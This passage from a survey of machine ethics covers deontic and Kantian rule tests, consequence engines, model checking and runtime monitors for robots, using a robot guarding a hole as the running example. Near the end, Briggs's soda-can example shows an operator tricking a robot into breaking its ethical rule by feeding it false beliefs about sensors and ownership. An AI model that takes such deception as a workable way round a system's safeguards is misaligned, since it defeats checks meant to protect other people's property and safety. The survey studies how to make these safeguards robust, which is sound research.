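If the collision would break her arm, blocking is also inconsistent with her later plans, so neither option passes, even though a broken arm may be much better than a fall. The designer would have to argue that she has implicitly consented to the lesser injury.

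The principle forbids the robot from pushing one person into the hole to save two others, as a program that minimises total harm would do. However, under the 2021 test, standing by is also inconsistent with the plans of the two who fall, so the robot has no acceptable option. The 2018 version may avoid this problem because Hooker and Kim leave "interferes with" undefined, so a designer could decide that standing by does not interfere with anyone.

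### Test propositions

Kim and colleagues want to use evidence about people without inferring what is right from what people do. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to post racist messages. Their solution is to insert the content of each action plan into the formula for each principle, which produces a test proposition. The plan is ethical only if this proposition is true. They use ethical theory to decide which proposition to test and evidence to check whether it is true.

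A utilitarian principle also requires the agent to be able to rationally believe that the action produces at least as much total expected utility as any available alternative that passes the other two tests.

| Rule | Test proposition, in words | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steal an item if you want it and can get away with it. | You could still get away with it if everyone did this. | how shop owners say they would react |
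| Use an ambulance's siren whenever it saves time. | The siren would still save time if every ambulance used it on every trip. | whether drivers would start to ignore sirens |
| Pull into traffic without waiting for a gap. | No ethical alternative has higher expected utility. | whether local drivers expect it |
| Do not brake for a pedestrian if another car is close behind. | Not braking is consistent with the pedestrian's plans. | the physics of the situation |

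In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, an earlier version of the article, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that opinion surveys would be of little use in the braking case. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so it is inconsistent with her plans. Braking could cause a rear-end crash, but the driver can rationally believe that the car behind may avoid one. Only braking passes the test, so the driver ought to brake. The method produces a positive duty by eliminating the alternatives, which works only if at least one option passes.

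The robot does not need to evaluate any of these propositions while it is working. In the paper in Nerode and Liu, Hooker proposes that a separate system evaluate them offline using machine learning. The robot's own program contains only the if-then rules. He argues that the program needs no special logic for exceptions, because each rule's reasons already specify when the rule applies.

### An informal standard of rationality

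Kim and colleagues borrow the notation of modal logic without defining a deductive system or a formal semantics, which they consider unnecessary for their purpose. A theorem prover therefore can't work with R_a, and people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether a test proposition is true.

Kim and colleagues apply different standards of possibility in the two examples. In the watch example, they treat it as impossible that every shop would leave its watches unguarded after a wave of thefts, although this is physically possible and just very unlikely. In the braking example, they accept that the car behind may avoid a crash even if this is improbable. The theft would pass under the standard used for braking. Under the standard used for the watch, braking would fail whenever a crash was very likely, and the driver would have no acceptable option.

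R_a is also ambiguous, because Hooker and Kim treat "a cannot rationally deny φ" and "a must rationally believe φ" as equivalent. They differ when the only rational response is to withhold judgement. Suppose the evidence on whether an action will injure someone is evenly balanced. The programmer can't rationally deny that it will, but doesn't have to believe that it will either. The action therefore violates that person's autonomy if R_a means "cannot deny", but not if it means "must believe". The first reading resembles allowing only actions believed harmless, and the second resembles forbidding only actions believed harmful.

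McDonald objects that judging what is rational to believe requires an understanding of belief and rationality that AI systems lack, and the ability to imagine a world where everyone acts on the same plan. This objection applies to the later plan to automate the tests, but not to the 2018 proposal, in which humans apply them. It is weaker than it was in 2022, because current language models can easily describe how shopkeepers would respond to mass theft. The models would still need a standard for deciding when such a prediction makes a belief irrational.

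Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives a more formal system with explicit inference rules for a similar principle, using an operator for what an agent wills instead of what it can rationally believe. A plan is impermissible if the agent contradicts itself by willing both the plan and its universal adoption. Olson proves that it is impermissible to make a false promise to repay a loan, to murder a rival for a job, or never to help anyone.

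These proofs depend on background facts that someone has to enter. One is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. If this were true, a single false promise anywhere would make all promises ineffective, and by Olson's rules even an honest promise to repay would be impermissible. Olson acknowledges that promising still works when people occasionally abuse it, and that the logic needs quantifiers such as "most" to represent this. He also accepts that it probably still takes moral judgement to describe an action properly, since a murderer could describe his plan as destroying a collection of cells.

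### Duties that fall on the programmer

Because *a* stands for the programmer, the test is what the programmer could rationally believe when writing the rule. The robot itself has no duty, so when it pushes a door into someone without looking, the programmer is at fault if it was irrational to believe that a robot following the rule would leave other people's plans intact.

This assigns responsibility sensibly, but it makes the autonomy principle very demanding, because one rule may run in thousands of robots. Suppose a programmer must choose between "block everyone who walks towards a hole" and "never block anyone". Over thousands of encounters, always blocking will be inconsistent with the plans of people who have seen the hole and intend to step over it, while never blocking will be inconsistent with the plans of people who haven't seen it. The programmer can't rationally deny that both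 groups exist, so both rules violate joint autonomy. A rule to block only people who haven't noticed the hole would pass, but a robot can't follow it if its camera doesn't show who has noticed. Consent might solve the problem in a factory where workers know about the robots and accept the rule, but not on a public street.

The generalisation principle also changes. If one company writes the software for every ambulance, every ambulance will use the siren once the company installs the rule. Universal use is then no longer hypothetical, and the test becomes an ordinary forecast of the consequences.

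Hooker and Kim (2019) argue in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that ethics constrains an autonomous agent from within, so a fully autonomous machine would have ethical duties of its own. The *a* in these formulas would then stand for the machine, and the tests would depend on what the machine itself could rationally believe.

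## From formulas to choices: filtering actions and checking the program

Hooker and Kim's tests help a programmer decide which rules to install. The robot still needs a program that applies the rules whenever it chooses an action, and somebody has to check that the program applies them correctly.

### When the prover finds nothing

Bringsjord and colleagues want robots to perform only actions that a program can prove permissible. A more lenient policy lets a robot do anything that the program has not proved forbidden. The two policies differ when the program can't prove the action either permissible or forbidden, because the ethical code doesn't cover it or because time runs out. They also differ when the ethical code contradicts itself.

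| Situation | Act only if permission is proved | Act unless a prohibition is proved |
|---|---|---|
| The prover shows that the action is permitted. | act | act |
| The prover shows that the action is forbidden. | don't act | don't act |
| The code doesn't cover the action. | stop and consult humans | act |
| The prover runs out of time. | stop and consult humans | act |
| The code contradicts itself. | act | don't act |

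In a contradictory code, every action is provably permitted and also provably forbidden. A robot that acts as soon as it finds a proof of permission could then do anything, so this policy, normally the more cautious one, becomes the more dangerous.

An action isn't provably permitted just because the prover fails to show that it is forbidden. Suppose the code contains only O¬*fall* and O¬*collision*, and let *lights* stand for "the robot turns on its headlights". Permission to turn them on is ¬O¬*lights*. The prover can't derive this, because the two duties are compatible with a ban on headlights. The designer has to add either the permission itself or the duty O *lights*, which implies the permission by axiom D. Bringsjord and colleagues expect a realistic code to classify every basic action as permissible, forbidden or obligatory, which is a lot of work when the robot has many possible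 actions.

If the prover reaches no verdict, they suspend the robot's behaviour while human overseers resolve the question. But in their hospital example, a robot that stops while people discuss whether it may give a pain drug delays the drug, which the benevolent code forbids. At the hole, a suspended robot lets the human fall. A designer therefore has to treat suspension as one of the robot's actions and test it like the others.

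Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that the code, the facts about the hospital and the general background knowledge would total at most four million formulas, and they believed that provers in 2006 could already handle that many quickly enough. The overseers would be much slower, even though the proofs use natural deduction, a style of reasoning that people can follow. The 2006 logic couldn't handle contrary-to-duty obligations. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents a framework that automates many deontic logics designed for them, so a designer could now combine the policy with one of those logics.

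### Deleting the forbidden moves

Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, take the lenient approach, which only requires the designer to know which actions are forbidden. They represent an unmanned aircraft's possible movements at an airport as a graph that connects every state to every other. A program replaces each transition that involves a forbidden action, such as turning right into an obstacle after 100 feet, with a loop that leaves the aircraft where it is.

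They then use the model checker NuSMV to check properties of the remaining graph. Checking whether there is a path on which the aircraft eventually takes off took about 60 milliseconds with 3 obstacles and 74 milliseconds with 40. The slowest check, whether the aircraft stays short of a certain distance on every path, took between 102 and 116 milliseconds.

These times are short enough for practical use, but most of the questions are only about whether a suitable path exists, not whether the aircraft will take it. The program also ignores the label "obligatory" when it deletes transitions, so an aircraft that ought to move forward when the runway is clear could stand still forever without using a forbidden transition.

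### The consequence engine step by step

The consequence engine of Dennis and colleagues uses simulation and arithmetic instead of proof. It works in six steps:

1. List the actions that the robot can perform now.
2. Simulate each action and store every outcome as a pair, such as (human, hole) for a human who has fallen into the hole.
3. Look up the severity of each outcome (0, 4 or 10).
4. Add up the severities for humans under each action, and keep the actions with the lowest total.
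5. Do the same for robots, considering only the actions that remain.
6. Pass the remaining actions to the robot's ordinary selection method, which picks the one that takes it closest to its goal.

Steps 4 and 5 use the same formula. For a type of actor h and a set of actions A, the engine keeps

{a ∈ A : for every a′ in A, S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′)}

where S(h, a) is the sum of the severities of all the stored outcomes for h under a.

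The table gives the totals for the hole, listing the human's severity before the robot's. It includes a fourth action, *cross*, in which the robot drives straight towards its goal and falls into the hole.

| Action | She walks on | She stops by herself |
|---|---|---|
| go | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| wait | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| block | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| cross | 10, 10 | 0, 10 |

If the simulation predicts that she will walk on, step 4 leaves only blocking. If it predicts that she will stop, step 4 removes blocking, step 5 removes crossing, and step 6 selects going rather than waiting because going brings the robot closer to its goal.

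Unlike the engine, Winfield's original rule leaves out the robot's own risks once the human's safety depends on what the robot does. Suppose the robot could reach her either by driving around the hole or by driving through it and wrecking itself. If she would be equally safe either way, Winfield's rule would allow both routes, while the engine would discard the route through the hole in step 5.

The strict order of the steps limits what designers can specify. Dennis and colleagues point out that designers can't use their language to put avoiding a very bad outcome for the robot ahead of avoiding a minor one for a human. For example, a designer may want a robot to come slightly too close to someone if it would otherwise be destroyed. An outcome also has the same severity in every context, which is too simple for a home robot that has to balance privacy against a duty to report.

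### Trials with real robots

In 2014, Winfield and his colleagues tested an earlier version of the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, with other e-pucks playing the humans.

According to Dennis and colleagues, the robot never fell into the hole, and when only one "human" was at risk, the robot rescued it every time. With two at risk, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so it rescued neither in about 42%. The result depended on noise, on which "human" moved first, and on whether the robot had time to reach both.

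The robots' program scored each action by a weighted sum of four factors: closeness to the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the humans, and closeness to the humans. It chose the action with the highest score instead of filtering actions in separate steps. In such a sum, progress towards the goal can outweigh danger to a human unless the weights prevent this, as they did in Winfield's version.

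Step-by-step filtering alone wouldn't solve the problem of two people in danger. If the robot can reach only one of them, blocking either person gives a total severity of 4 + 10 = 14 for humans, while doing nothing gives 20. Both rescues pass the filter, so the engine chooses between them by distance to the goal. The engine also has no rule that makes the robot finish a rescue it has begun. If the engine recalculates after every movement, the robot may turn from one person towards the other and reach neither in time.

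### How a model checker tests a formula about beliefs

Trials cover only a sample of what a robot might do, whereas model checking covers every run of a program. Suppose a robot has two rules. If it believes the human is in danger, it blocks her, and if it believes the way to its goal is clear, it goes there. A designer wants to check

□(B_r *danger* → *blocks*)

which means that whenever the robot believes the human is in danger, it blocks her. The robot can have or lack each belief, so there are four cases, and the model checker tries them all. It finds a violation in the case where the robot has both beliefs, because both rules then apply and the program may follow the one for going. The checker reports the run that led to the violation, and the programmer can repair the program by giving the blocking rule priority. A tester who only tried situations with one belief at a time would have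 missed the fault.

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, a model checker for agent programs. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) write in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that AJPF's main advantage is that it checks the code the agent will run, not a separate description of it. The check happens before the robot starts work, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

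However, AJPF works on Java programs and needs a finite number of states. Dennis and colleagues therefore rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a grid of 5 × 5 squares. The hole is in the middle, and the robot and two humans start along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human may or may not move towards the hole. There are four combinations of human movements per step, so five steps produce up to 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences.

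AJPF established that the robot always reaches its goal, but not that the humans never fall. They sometimes fall because the robot moves in a straight line, and in some runs the hole lies between it and the human who needs help.

### A rescue formula that holds for both humans

The researchers then tried a weaker claim, which they number 6. As they explain it in English, the box covers the whole conditional:

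□((B_r *danger* ∧ B_r *path*) → □¬B_r *fallen*)

So once the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it can reach her safely, it never believes afterwards that she has fallen. In the paper, however, the brackets are in a different place:

□(B_r *danger* ∧ B_r *path*) → □¬B_r *fallen*

The box here covers only the condition, so the printed formula means that if the robot believes at every moment that the human is in danger and that it has a path to her, it never believes that she has fallen. The robot can't tell that a human is in danger until she has moved, so this condition is false in every run. The printed formula is therefore true even for a robot that ignores everybody. This is probably a notational slip, but anyone who repeats the check should use the version that matches the English.

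Even the correct version can be true when a human is likely to fall. The researchers proved it for both humans, then exported their program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM calculated that human 1 never falls and that human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. The formula is true for human 2 because the robot never has both beliefs before she falls. Usually the hole is in the way, so the robot doesn't believe that it has a path.

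The robot's own first move causes this. Before either human has come near the hole, it drives to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there it can't reach human 2. The engine considers only one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless move will leave the robot with no good options later. Formula 6 doesn't require the robot to look ahead either, because it requires a rescue only when a path exists and doesn't require the robot to keep a path open.

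(The 72% isn't comparable with the results of the physical trials. In the grid, the robot can cross the whole arena in one step and the humans move at random, whereas the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole.)

### Testing the engine on 65,536 cases

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and four possible outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides and the robot collides. Each action could have any combination of these outcomes, including none. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four actions, and AJPF checked them all.

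The engine originally had no beliefs for a formula to describe, so the researchers changed it to store predicted outcomes and selected actions as beliefs. They could then check formula 7, which requires that if the engine selects a₁ despite predicting a human fall, it also predicts one for a₂, a₃ and a₄. The printed box again covers only the condition. The printed version is therefore trivially true, because before the engine selects anything, it has no belief that it selected a₁.

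We can see why the intended version holds without using a model checker:

1. If a₁ makes the human fall, her total under a₁ is at least 10.
2. The engine selects a₁ only if no other action has a lower total for her, so her total under each of the others is also at least 10.
3. In this test, an action without a fall gives her a total of at most 4, for a single collision.
4. Therefore every other action makes her fall too.

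All four actions include a human fall in 8⁴ = 4,096 of the 65,536 cases, or one in sixteen. In the other cases, the engine always avoids the fall.

Step 3 depends on the test allowing only one human collision per action. If an action could involve three people, the engine would select one fall (severity 10) over three collisions (total severity 12), and formula 7 would be false. Dennis and colleagues add severities partly so that the engine can minimise the number of people harmed, but their test doesn't include a case with several people. A designer could fix this by giving a fall a severity of more than four times the largest possible number of collisions, though this severity would have to be very large for a robot in a crowd.

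Formula 8 concerns the robot's own safety. If the engine has selected a₁ and predicts that a₁ ends with the robot in the hole, then under every other action the human falls, the robot falls or the human collides with something. This holds because every other action has either a higher total for the human than a₁ or the same total. If the total is higher, the action harms her. If it is the same, the engine has compared the robot's totals, so the robot's total under the other action must be at least 10. In the test, this is possible only if the robot falls.

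Unlike formula 7, formula 8 remains true with any number of people, because it doesn't require the harm to humans to be serious. It is satisfied when the robot drives into the hole to avoid bumping into one person. Most people would find that excessive if the robot were expensive and the bump slight, but the researchers intended this order of priorities.

### Counting broken rules instead of adding severities

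Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, rank ethical properties by priority instead of summing severities. In their C program, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. To compare two actions, the program counts how many properties each violates at the highest priority, and moves to a lower priority only if the counts are equal. The numbers only set an order, so they don't mean that life is twice as important as truthfulness.

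In one example, an attacker asks for somebody's location. Telling the truth endangers a life, and lying violates truthfulness, so the program prefers to lie. The designer doesn't need to write an exception for lies that save lives. The program also reports that the lie violates truthfulness, so a human reviewer can see the tradeoff.

If the designer gives falls a higher priority, this prevents many collisions from outweighing a fall. But each property is either violated or not, however many people are affected. Suppose two people are walking towards the hole, and the robot can save one of them by colliding with her:

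| Action | Does anyone fall? | Does anyone collide? |
|---|---|---|
| save one person | yes | yes |
| do nothing | yes | no |

The actions tie on falls, so the program compares collisions and selects inaction, which lets two people fall instead of one. The consequence engine would have selected the rescue, because its total is 14, compared with 20 for inaction. A designer could fix Drechsler and Plump's program by writing a separate property for each person.

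The program rejects an action that violates a "hard" property if any alternative doesn't violate it. In the sample list, non-discrimination is hard and protection of life isn't. The program would therefore let someone die if the only way to save them used a discriminatory criterion. Drechsler and Plump present the list only as an illustration, but it shows how marking one property as hard can override every priority.

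If two actions violate exactly the same properties, the program reports that the ethical model gives no reason to prefer either. Reporting the tie is more honest than choosing arbitrarily, especially when both actions are bad. A human can then choose, the designer can add a property, or the robot can use a practical criterion such as distance. But a robot in an empty corridor has hundreds of harmless options at every moment, so it should ask for help only when the tied actions violate something.

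### Choosing between plans

Robots often choose whole plans instead of single movements. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with an ethical policy built into its choice of plans. The researchers verified that, to the best of its beliefs, the agent chooses the most ethical plan available. Members of the same group had earlier shown that an agent carries out a plan it knows to be unethical only when it has no ethical plan, and that it then chooses the least unethical one. Such a program can still act when every option breaks a duty. At the hole, it would block if its policy ranked a collision as less unethical than a fall.

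Checking a real agent program can take a long time. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), verifying four properties of the group's unmanned aircraft took four days. Ghosh and Smith adapted their airport example from this study. Their checks took only milliseconds because NuSMV searched a small graph of movements rather than an agent's program.

The guarantee also covers only the agent's existing plans. If a robot's only plans are to go and to wait, it passes the check while the human falls. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) addresses this with an "ethical layer" that can create new options. The layer predicts and evaluates the results of each proposed action, and can then prohibit an action or force the robot to perform one. If no action is satisfactory, it uses the predictions to search for a better one. For example, if it predicts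 that opening a door will hit someone, it can propose warning that person first. Vanderelst and Winfield tested a minimal version on a humanoid robot, with a second robot standing in for the human, and report that it kept the second robot from harm.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue that a layer that can only veto actions isn't enough, because a robot must sometimes act to prevent harm. They therefore extended the layer with a planner that generates rescue plans and a recorder that logs the layer's decisions so that people can examine them after an accident.

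Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision rules in BDIPython, their own Python library for programming agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Another program translates the same rules into a form that AJPF can check. This improves on the 2015 study, where the researchers had to rewrite the engine by hand, although a translation fault could still make the checked rules differ from the ones on the robot. Bremner's team verified that the rules obey Asimov's three laws and tested them on real robots. They describe the result as the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning.

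They chose Asimov's laws because the laws are simple and well known, not because they are a good ethical code. For example, the laws give no guidance if two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. Model checking can't show whether a code is good. Dyoub and Lisi describe an "ethical Turing test" that addresses that question by comparing a machine's choices in dilemmas with an ethicist's. The machine passes if enough of its choices match. Such a test covers only the dilemmas that someone thought to include.

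Bremner and colleagues aim to prove that a robot acts for the right reasons, meaning that its choices follow the code given what it believes, even if those beliefs are false. They accept that nobody can prove that it will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world.

### Duties that last, change and have deadlines

The formulas that Dennis and colleagues checked contain no obligation operator. The researchers decided that a robot ought to avoid falls and then checked whether it does, so the duty is implicit in their choice of formula. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, write obligations explicitly with the operator O, which they combine with operators for time, including □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and "until". Each moment has its own non-empty set of ideal worlds, so duties can change over time but never contradict one another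 at a given moment.

The order of the operators matters when duties change. Suppose a manager tells a robot in the morning to stay out of a hospital ward from then on, but cancels the instruction at noon. Let *out* stand for "the robot is outside the ward".

- O□*out* means that it ought now to be the case that the robot stays out from now on. This is true in the morning.
- □O*out* means that, at every moment from now on, the robot ought to be out. This is false in the morning, because the duty ends at noon.

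A designer who wants a permanent ban on harm should write □O¬*harm*, since O□¬*harm* could be true now even if a later change made harm permissible. The two formulas would be equivalent if the ideal worlds stayed the same all day.

Duties to help need a deadline. O◇*rescue* means it ought to be the case that the robot eventually rescues the human. The robot hasn't broken this duty no matter how long it has waited, because it may still rescue the human.

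Drechsler and Plump suggest writing deadlines in PSL, a language for specifying the behaviour of computer chips. Their sample rule uses the operator next_a[1..2] to require assistance within two steps of detecting a threat to life. In standard PSL, however, this operator requires assistance at both steps. A designer who wants help by the second step at the latest should use next_e[1..2], which requires it at at least one of them.

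Priya and Rao apply their logic to COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. Using a theorem prover, they found that both systems violate some fairness and discrimination properties but satisfy others. This kind of check has to test whether a property holds, not whether it ought to hold. "Loan decisions ought not to depend on gender" can be true of a system whose decisions do depend on gender, since Oφ does not imply φ.

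*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) makes this step explicit. The researchers collected ethical issues from an institutional ethics review, a data protection assessment, the research literature and the EU AI Act. They wrote the resulting requirements as obligations and prohibitions over time, then converted these into logical constraints that a program can verify. In such a conversion, □O¬*shared*, the duty never to share a patient's data, would become □¬*shared*, which is true only if nobody ever shares the data.

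Neither language includes a belief operator. Both can express that a robot ought never to push a door into someone, but not that it ought never to push a door when it believes someone is behind it. For a robot with imperfect sensors, a designer would have to add a belief operator, for example as in □(B_r[push]*harm* → O¬do(push)).

Obligations can also help correct learned behaviour. A reinforcement learning agent uses rewards to learn a policy, which specifies the action to take in each state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present one algorithm that checks whether an agent has the right obligations and another that modifies its policy to meet them. Their logic derives obligations from expected value. They argue that working with formulas makes the trade-offs easier to see than adjusting the rewards does. Their examples include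 small grid worlds and simplified models of neural networks' policies.

### Rules that change while the robot is working

A check that takes days has to happen before the robot starts work, so it covers only the rules in force at that time. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* noted in 2020 that model checkers could not keep up in real time with changes in an aircraft's surroundings and in the policies that apply to it.

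De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) therefore enforce ethical rules while a system is running, using firefighting drones as their example. They can add or remove rules without rebuilding the system. The rules are in a format called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. A rule for the hole might be:

- **when** a human walks towards the hole
- **then** block her path within one second
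- **unless** she has seen the hole

*Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) describes rules of this kind that can include time limits like the one above and clauses that suspend a rule until some condition is met. The researchers turn the rules into a mathematical model that they can test and then run as part of the system. A designer who changes the rules later should test the new set as a whole. If someone adds a rule that the robot must never touch a person, for example, that rule and the earlier one may each be sensible, but the robot can't obey both when somebody walks towards the hole.

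Another option is to check the robot's behaviour as it happens. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a monitor that checks whether an overhead robot in a simulated warehouse keeps the required distance from a human worker. A monitor doesn't have to examine every possible run, so it can work with systems that are too complex for a model checker. But it can report a violation only after it has occurred, so the rule must include a margin that gives the robot time to stop once the monitor detects that it is too close.

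Monitoring can also reveal faults that don't appear in simulation. Farrell and colleagues also describe a project on robots that grasp space debris, in which monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on a physical robot showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

Farrell and colleagues consider assuring autonomous systems an unsolved problem. They note that programs based on explicit symbols and rules are usually easier to verify, while machine learning usually works better on large and complex tasks. Luckcuck and colleagues propose using neural networks for limited tasks such as recognising objects, and an agent with explicit beliefs and plans to make the decisions. AJPF can then check every decision the agent might make, but not whether the neural network has recognised the object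 correctly.

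## Where the beliefs and the label of harm come from

A model checker can prove that a robot never selects an action it believes will harm someone. People's safety also depends on how accurate those beliefs are and which outcomes the designer has labelled as harm.

### Obeying the rule while the human falls

Suppose a designer has proved □(B_r[a]*fall* → ¬do(a)) for every action a of the robot at the hole. The camera shows the human walking towards the hole. The robot's simulator assumes that people stop at an edge they can see, but she is reading her phone. So the robot believes [go]¬*fall* and drives to its goal, and she falls in.

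The robot hasn't broken the rule, because it never believed that going would end in a fall. It has also obeyed the stricter rule of acting only when it believes the action is harmless. Only the version without the belief operator, □([a]*fall* → ¬do(a)), is false. Nobody can prove that version from the robot's program alone, because it also depends on what the human does. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's capabilities limit the performance of any system built around their consequence engine.

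A perfect simulator wouldn't be enough either if it simulated only one action at a time. That is how the robot in the researchers' grid came to make its harmless first move to the far corner, from which it couldn't reach one of the humans. To exclude this move, the designer would have to require a belief about the following action as well:

B_r[corner]([go]¬*fall* ∨ [wait]¬*fall* ∨ [block]¬*fall*)

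This means "robot r believes that, however the move to the corner turns out, at least one of its next actions will keep the human out of the hole". The formula would have been false in the grid, so the requirement would have ruled out the corner. Looking further ahead soon takes a lot of computation. A robot that can choose from 25 squares at each step and plans five moves ahead has up to 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, sequences to consider, before it allows for the humans' movements.

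### Briggs's towers of soda cans

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner would behave unethically if it received the wrong inputs. To isolate the problem, he imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator wants to destroy a red tower that belongs to someone else. Briggs improves the robot after each failure.

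| Robot | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| refuses direct orders to knock down the tower | orders it to drive straight ahead | The tower falls. |
| also foresees where driving will take it, but believes whatever the operator tells it | claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green | The tower falls. |
| also checks its own sensors | claims that the owner has given him the tower | The tower falls. |
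| stops believing anyone who has given a forbidden order | gives such an order by mistake, then tries to explain | The robot ignores him and becomes useless. |

The ethical rule is the same in every row, and the robot never knowingly breaks it. The first robot has no belief about what driving forward will do. The next two have false beliefs. The false belief about ownership is especially hard to prevent because no sensor can detect who owns a tower. A robot near people has the same difficulty with consent and allergies.

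Adding more predictions doesn't fully solve the problem. The red tower might be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might fall into it. A robot that tried to consider every such possibility could spend all its time calculating. Briggs connects this to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without examining all of them.

### Caution, monitoring and a second look

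A cautious default protects people when the robot has no belief about whether an action is harmful. The first of Briggs's robots would have stayed still if its program had required a belief that driving forward was harmless. But the default does not protect against false beliefs, since a robot that wrongly believes an action is harmless is still allowed to take it.

A robot can also become more cautious with experience. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in 2009 that a robot keep a count of its ethical errors, which he called "guilt", and act more conservatively as the count rises. Briggs suggests treating the count as a measure of how far the robot can trust its own ethical competence. This is easy to do, because the robot doesn't have to find out what went wrong. However, the count rises only after the robot has done something wrong and learned of it.

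Monitoring can sometimes catch a false belief earlier. If the simulator predicts that the human will stop a metre from the hole and she walks past that point, a monitor can reject the prediction while the robot still has time to block her. This works only if the monitor can detect her. If it uses the same camera as the simulator, a dirty lens will give both of them bad data.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that corrects actions as well as detecting violations. It can work with a learned policy without access to the policy's internals. For each action that the policy proposes, the filter looks for a similar action that violates the designer's norms less, by minimising

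(distance from the proposed action)² + η × (size of the violation)

Suppose the policy proposes driving past a person at 2 metres per second, and the limit is 1. With η = 1, the filter selects 1.5 metres per second, which is still above the limit. It slows the robot to the limit only if η is at least 2. The designer therefore has to choose how much weight the filter gives the norm relative to the original plan.

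Batzorig and colleagues point out that consequence engines judge single actions or short plans. The researchers extend their own calculation to violations over a longer sequence of predicted states, which could help a robot avoid the far corner. But the filter still uses the robot's estimate of its surroundings. If the robot doesn't detect the person, the filter finds no violation and leaves the speed at 2 metres per second.

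A duty to gather information deals with the source of the error. In the hole example, it might require the robot to check whether the human is looking at the ground. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she hasn't noticed the hole. Blocking her immediately has a severity of 4. If the robot can first find out whether she has noticed, it needs to block her only half the time, so the expected severity falls to 2.

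The delay may cause the robot to arrive too late. Let q be the probability that the robot gets there too late after looking, given that she hasn't noticed the hole. The expected severity is then 0.5 × (4(1 − q) + 10q) = 2 + 3q. Looking first is better as long as q is below two thirds. The designer should therefore treat looking as an action with its own possible outcomes, not as something the robot always does first.

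Briggs proposes a similar duty for orders. Before the robot decides that an operator is malicious, it should find out whether he knows the rule, realises that the order would break it, and still wants the order carried out. This would stop the robot from judging an operator malicious for an honest mistake. But a dishonest operator can lie in his answers, and Briggs doesn't claim to have a full solution.

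### Harm compared with what would have happened

Even a robot with perfect beliefs needs a definition of harm. In most formulas in this field, *harm* is a label that the designer attaches to certain outcomes. The consequence engine uses a severity score instead. Both the label and the score depend only on what happens. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

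Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Two treatments each leave 80% of patients alive.

| Treatment | Effect | Patients it saves | Patients it kills who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | cures 80%, kills 20% | 40% | 10% |

A score based on survival alone can't distinguish the treatments, but doctors prefer the first because it never harms anyone. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, which in this case is no treatment:

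harm = expected value of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

U is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The agent maximises utility minus λ times harm, so with any λ above 0 it chooses the first treatment.

Adding up severities can require a robot to push one person into a hole to save two others, a problem this penalty addresses. Let a safe person have a utility of 1 and a fallen one 0, and let the default be to do nothing. Pushing raises total utility by 1, because two people gain and one loses, but it does 1 unit of harm. If we extend the penalty to several people by adding up the harms, any λ above 1 forbids the push. The penalty is not an absolute ban, because λ would have to be above 4 to forbid pushing one person to save five.

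Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

- The person ends up with less than the default utility.
- The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The action *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not have left them even worse off.

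"Caused" has a technical meaning here. To test whether an action was a cause, we may imagine a different action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. This matters if the robot knocks the human into the hole a moment before she would have walked into it. She would have fallen without the push, so we would find no harm by simply comparing the push with doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that she didn't walk in by herself. She then stays out of the hole if the robot doesn't push her, so the push harmed her.

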